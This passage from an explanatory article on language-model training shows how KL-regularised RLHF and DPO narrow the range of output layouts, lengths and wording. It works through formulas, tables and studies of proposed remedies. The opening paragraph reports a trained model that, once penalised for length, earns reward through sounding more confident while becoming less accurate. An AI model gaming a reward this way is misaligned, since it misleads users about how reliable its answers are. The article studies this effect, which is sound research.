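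Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using reinforcement learning, with a reward penalty for each token it generated. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

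Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence are correlated with each other and with quality, so a model that can't gain reward from one may gain it from another. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found too little reported evidence to rule this out for any of them. Their experiment didn't test layout, but a developer who checks only length could similarly miss a new formatting pattern.

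### How training turns scores into probabilities

Even a small difference in reward can have a large effect on the model's output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(p‖p₀)

Here *p* is the model in training, *p₀* is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Papers often call *p₀* the reference model, but it has nothing to do with the human reference set. The best possible solution is:

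p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The reward for answer *y* is *r*, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula lets us rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(p‖p*). The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and the KL divergence is smallest when *p* equals *p\**, so *p\** maximizes the objective. DPO has the same optimum, but it learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

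Suppose the starting model writes 50% plain paragraphs, 30% lists and 20% answers with headings, as in the human set used earlier to explain the collision ratio. The rewards are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Plain | List | Headings | Collision ratio to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 1.76 |
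| 0.01 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.99% | 2.63 |

For β = 0.05, the three shares are multiplied by exp(20), exp(22) and exp(24), so the ratio of headings to plain text grows by a factor of about 55. In the first row, training makes the layouts more varied because the rarest layout earns just enough extra reward to even out the shares. The narrowing therefore depends on both which layout earns the most reward and how strongly training optimises for reward.

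The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the reward difference divided by β matters. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When β is 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by more than 10⁴³.

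*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", but the proof shows only that every answer the starting model can give keeps a probability above zero. The model's outputs can still become extremely narrow. For example, plain text in the last row of the table still has a probability above zero, but it is only about one in 200 million.

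### Which preferences narrow the output?

The same formula shows when a length preference would narrow the range of lengths. Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers to one request follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 80, and β is 0.05.

| Reward | Mean after training | SD after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.1 for every extra 100 words | 428 words | 80 words |
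| Highest at 300 words, and 0.1 lower at 200 or 400 | 300 words | 42 words |

If the reward favors longer answers, rising by *c* per word, the mean length at the optimum increases by c × SD² / β and the standard deviation doesn't change. If the reward favors one ideal length, falling by *k* times the squared distance from it, the optimum reduces the variance to 1 / (1/SD² + 2k/β). When that ideal length is the same for every request, the average lengths for different requests also move closer together.

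The coefficient of variation falls even in the first row, from 0.27 to 0.19, but only because the mean has risen.

Typicality bias has a narrowing effect of its own. If several answers have the same true quality, their probabilities at the optimum are proportional to p₀ raised to a power:

γ = 1 + α / β

An exponent above 1 shifts probability towards the answers that were already most likely under the starting model, much as a lower temperature would if it applied to whole answers. If γ is 2 and each layout counts as a single answer, the shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11%, and the collision ratio is 1.32.

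Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their estimates must be converted. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. With β at 0.1, γ is then 1.06 instead of 6.7, which is like lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.95. With β at 0.01, the equivalent temperature is about 0.64. Typicality bias could therefore have a small or a large effect, depending on the penalty β and the length of the answers.

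### When all good answers earn the same reward

In mathematics and programming, training often gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. At the optimum, the correct answers then keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues see this as a weakness, because a correct answer that was rare at the start remains less likely than a common one. But it also means that the optimum adds no narrowing among the correct answers.

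Actual training can do worse than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer with 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. In all but one of the runs with ordinary training, the model ended up giving only a single answer, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A more common answer comes up more often during training, so it gets more reinforcement, which makes it more common still. In their simplified model, the ratio between two answers changes at this rate:

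change in ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here *a* is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model answers "1" 30% of the time, "2" 20% of the time, and gives a wrong answer the other 50% of the time. If training follows this equation until only 1% of the answers are wrong, the model will answer "1" about 82% of the time and "2" about 17% of the time, although both earned the same reward throughout.

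If every possible answer earned the same reward, all the *a* values would be zero and the shares would not change. The effect requires a mix of good and bad answers, which is the normal case. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation also holds with a KL penalty, but the penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards its starting value. At the optimum, "1" would again be 1.5 times as common as "2". The collapsed Qwen runs therefore suggest that training ended far from the optimum, or that the starting model had a very strong preference.

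Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs, so that common answers lose their advantage. They tested this on grid puzzles, reasoning problems with several valid solutions, and molecule design, but not on the length or layout of ordinary text.

### Would a different penalty help?

The KL divergence isn't symmetrical. The usual penalty, KL(p‖p₀), is often said to make a model concentrate on a few kinds of answer, while the reversed one, KL(p₀‖p), is supposed to make it cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this rule of thumb doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, because the reward also shapes the optimum. With the reversed penalty, the optimum is:

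p*(y) = β × p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

The constant Λ is slightly above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three layouts with β at 0.05, the reversed penalty gives 12% plain text, 13% lists and 75% headings. The collision ratio is 1.56, compared with 1.76 for the usual penalty. With β at 0.01, headings reach 95%. Reversing the penalty protects rare layouts better in this example, but the output still narrows. When rewards are equal, both penalties leave the relative probabilities unchanged.

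GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. Their method, MARA, takes the most probable of the good answers, *z*, and gives every other good answer *y* this reward:

new reward = r(z) + β × [ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y)]

The extra reward exactly cancels the starting model's preference, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs then produced both about equally often.

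The results on creative questions from real chatbot users were less clear. These are the scores for a small Qwen model before and after training with two ordinary methods (GRPO and RLOO) and with MARA:

| Training | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
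| MARA, reversed penalty | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Every kind of training made the wording more varied and the meaning less varied. MARA produced more distinct kinds of answer than ordinary training, but the standard errors are about 0.25, so only the reversed version's gain is clearly larger than chance. MARA didn't restore the variety of meaning.

A model that reached MARA's optimum could also be over-dispersed, because people don't write every acceptable layout equally often.

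### What happens to minority preferences

Raters often disagree, and the reward then depends on how many of them prefer each answer. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show what this implies for a choice between two answers. If a share *s* of raters prefers an answer, its probability at the optimum is proportional to:

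p₀ × s^(1/β)

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, an answer preferred by 80% of raters ends up with a probability of 99.9999%. Even a 51% majority becomes 60% with β at 0.1 and 98% with β at 0.01.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that this also explains the loss of variety in wording. If raters have almost no preference between two synonyms, the model may still use one of them nearly every time. This effect requires at least a slight preference, because under their formula an exactly even split among raters would leave the starting probabilities unchanged.

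Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, separates two parts of the KL penalty. One part rewards entropy, which is the variety of the model's answers, and the other rewards answers that the starting model finds likely:

objective = average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the starting model

In this formula, α is the weight on variety and is unrelated to typicality bias. When α equals β, the objective is the ordinary one. Raising α has the same effect as raising the temperature of the fully trained model, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. If α is twice β, the 4%, 16% and 80% in the layout example become 13%, 27% and 60%, and the collision ratio falls from 1.76 to 1.19.

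Unlike ordinary temperature, Soft Preference Learning preserves the ranking of whole answers, so a good answer stays more likely than a garbled one. In one example, a model trained with DPO wrote two short stories about a doctor, and both featured a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories turned into fragments of code. The stories from Soft Preference Learning had different doctors and relatives and remained mostly readable.

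The researchers also trained Mistral 7B with both DPO and Soft Preference Learning and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, which covered meaning, logical disagreement and content. Soft Preference Learning balanced quality and diversity better than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine pairings. It beat every sampling method they tried, including top-p and min-p, in six of the nine.

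Soft Preference Learning scored 10% higher than DPO, and 4% higher than DPO with a raised temperature, on hard school maths problems where one correct answer in 128 attempts was enough. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely method helps. Soft Preference Learning also brought the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closer to its accuracy.

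More variety eventually reduced quality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some disagreement between raters is error, in which case following the majority more closely is an improvement. Matching raters' preferences also differs from matching human writing, because people may prefer to read answers with headings even if they rarely write headings themselves.

### Evidence from trained models

The formulas describe the end point of perfect training, so they can't show how much real models narrow. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured this in an early and influential experiment, reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO. After each stage, they generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

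Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but they contradicted one another about as much. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less.

Another comparison helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training method. The researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, without further training. Across posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. The reward model's preferences alone therefore can't explain the small loss of variety across posts. But choosing one summary in 16 is mild selection, and stronger selection with the same reward model might have reduced variety.

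In this experiment, a stronger KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries of the same post. In theory, it should preserve more variety by keeping the model closer to the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues don't explain this result. It is a reason to be cautious about predicting a real model's behaviour from the optimum alone.

Initial tests of models that follow general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that no narrowing occurred. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, and reinforcement learning had made the answers longer. The SFT model had also learned from answers by a single OpenAI model, so it may have had less variety to lose.

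Later comparisons also suggest that the effect depends on the model and its earlier training. In the model family that Zhang and colleagues followed, poems lost more variety during SFT than during DPO, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a base Olmo 3 model removed very little. According to *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, SFT and reward-based training also affect different things, because the variety of a model's next-token predictions doesn't change in the same way as the variety of its finished texts.

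Very little of this work measures how much lengths or layouts vary. Kirk and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues, and Slocum and colleagues mainly compare wording, meaning and ideas. Research on length bias covers which lengths raters prefer and reward models score higher, and whether answers become longer or shorter. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement, because they tracked the share of answers with bold type or lists during training. When a feature is either present or absent, the share of answers that have it also determines how much the answers vary in that feature.
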